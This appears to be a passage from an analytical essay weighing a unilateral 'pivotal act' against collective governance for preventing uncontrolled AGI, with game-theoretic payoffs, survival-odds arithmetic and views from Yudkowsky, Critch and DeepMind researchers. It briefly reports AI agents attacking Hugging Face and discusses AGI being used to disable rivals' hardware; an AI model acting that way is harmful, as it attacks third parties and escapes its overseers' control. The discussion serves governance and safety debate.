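People who favour a pivotal act, in which one group ends the danger with a single action, can cite this record. If the danger ends only when nobody can build an uncontrolled AGI, and treaties without enforcement seldom change what governments do, then waiting for a collective solution looks like accepting disaster. *AGI Ruin* adds that time is short and that weak measures won't work.

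Critch objected that planning such an act would frighten rivals into racing and could lead to open conflict. In the game of two firms and a safeguard, for example, a firm should keep its safeguard only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. Now suppose a rival that pulls ahead will also destroy the firm's hardware, so that the firm's payoff for being the only one to keep its safeguard falls from 0 to −10. The firm must then be about 93% sure.

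Yudkowsky and another reader of Critch's post found his collective example too vague. The other reader wanted to compare particular outcomes. In the standard example of a pivotal act, the reader noted, nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, so it is clear why that world would be safe from one. The reader knew of no equally concrete collective proposal, and argued that the advantages of sharing the work matter little if no shared plan could reach a safe outcome.

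A third participant objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance, arguing that plans with many steps and parties can obscure the part that is supposed to save the world, which makes flaws harder to spot. Extra steps could also delay the most careful developer at the worst moment. The participant suggested a less destructive act, in which a developer uses AGI to create fast-running emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers then monitor AI projects and intervene locally. The participant would choose a process instead if the search showed that it was more likely to succeed.

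It is fair to ask for a concrete plan, but "burn all GPUs" specifies only a result. Nobody has explained how an AGI would do it safely, and Yudkowsky offered it as an illustration, not a plan. Governments could also pursue the same result together, since few companies can make the most advanced chips and governments already decide who may buy many of them. The American licensing system is far from sufficient, because it covers only exports and chips are still smuggled into China, but inspections could extend it. MIRI's decision in 2023 to work for an agreement among governments also suggests that at least some people who shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger came to think a collective plan was worth pursuing.

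DeepMind's safety researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the facts. One of them, summarising the team's opinions in 2022, thought most would give a low probability that a single action by a small group would be necessary. They also shared Critch's worries about planning such an action. This is one person's summary of one team, at a company that might itself be able to attempt such an act. Still, it shows that people who build these systems can take the danger seriously without accepting that a pivotal act is necessary.

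### The same tests for acting alone

A unilateral act avoids vetoes and slow ratification, but it is still an arrangement among people and can fail in several of the same ways as collective efforts.

A small group is easier to capture than many legislatures. Nvidia won permission to sell chips to China mainly by persuading the president. A company about to build AGI would come under heavy pressure from its government and investors, and it might also give in to its own politics. A participant in the DeepMind discussion warned that people carrying out a pivotal act would be extremely tempted to remake the world to suit their ideology. The participant said that any such act should change nothing except AI safety, but nobody could enforce that limit. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause after 29 months, under ordinary competition.

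The group could also misjudge its own systems, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This risk grows with the number of groups that might act alone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AGI is safe enough to use, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Under a consensus rule, all five would have to be wrong for the mistake to take effect.

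Acting alone would not solve the problem of many hands either, since responsibility can disappear inside one company. A group that succeeded in acting alone would also be beyond the reach of any court or regulator. In both scenarios, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated power centralisation at least as likely to cause catastrophe as governance failure. Their confidence intervals are wide, but the estimates do not support the idea that concentrated power is the smaller risk.

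Whether a pivotal act is worth attempting depends on the odds of surviving without it. Suppose the act works only if the group builds AGI first, the AGI does what its builders intend, the act stops every rival, and the group uses its power well afterwards. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, the act succeeds 24% of the time. If a failed attempt halves the world's chance of survival, then trying improves the odds only if that chance would otherwise have been below about 39%. If each step has a 50% chance, the threshold falls to about 12%.

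Yudkowsky thinks the world's chances are so poor that even a unilateral act that would probably fail might improve them. Someone who gives collective efforts an even chance should reject the act on either set of numbers. Planning the act could also lower the odds of surviving without it, because rivals might learn of the plan and begin to race before anyone knew whether the act could work.
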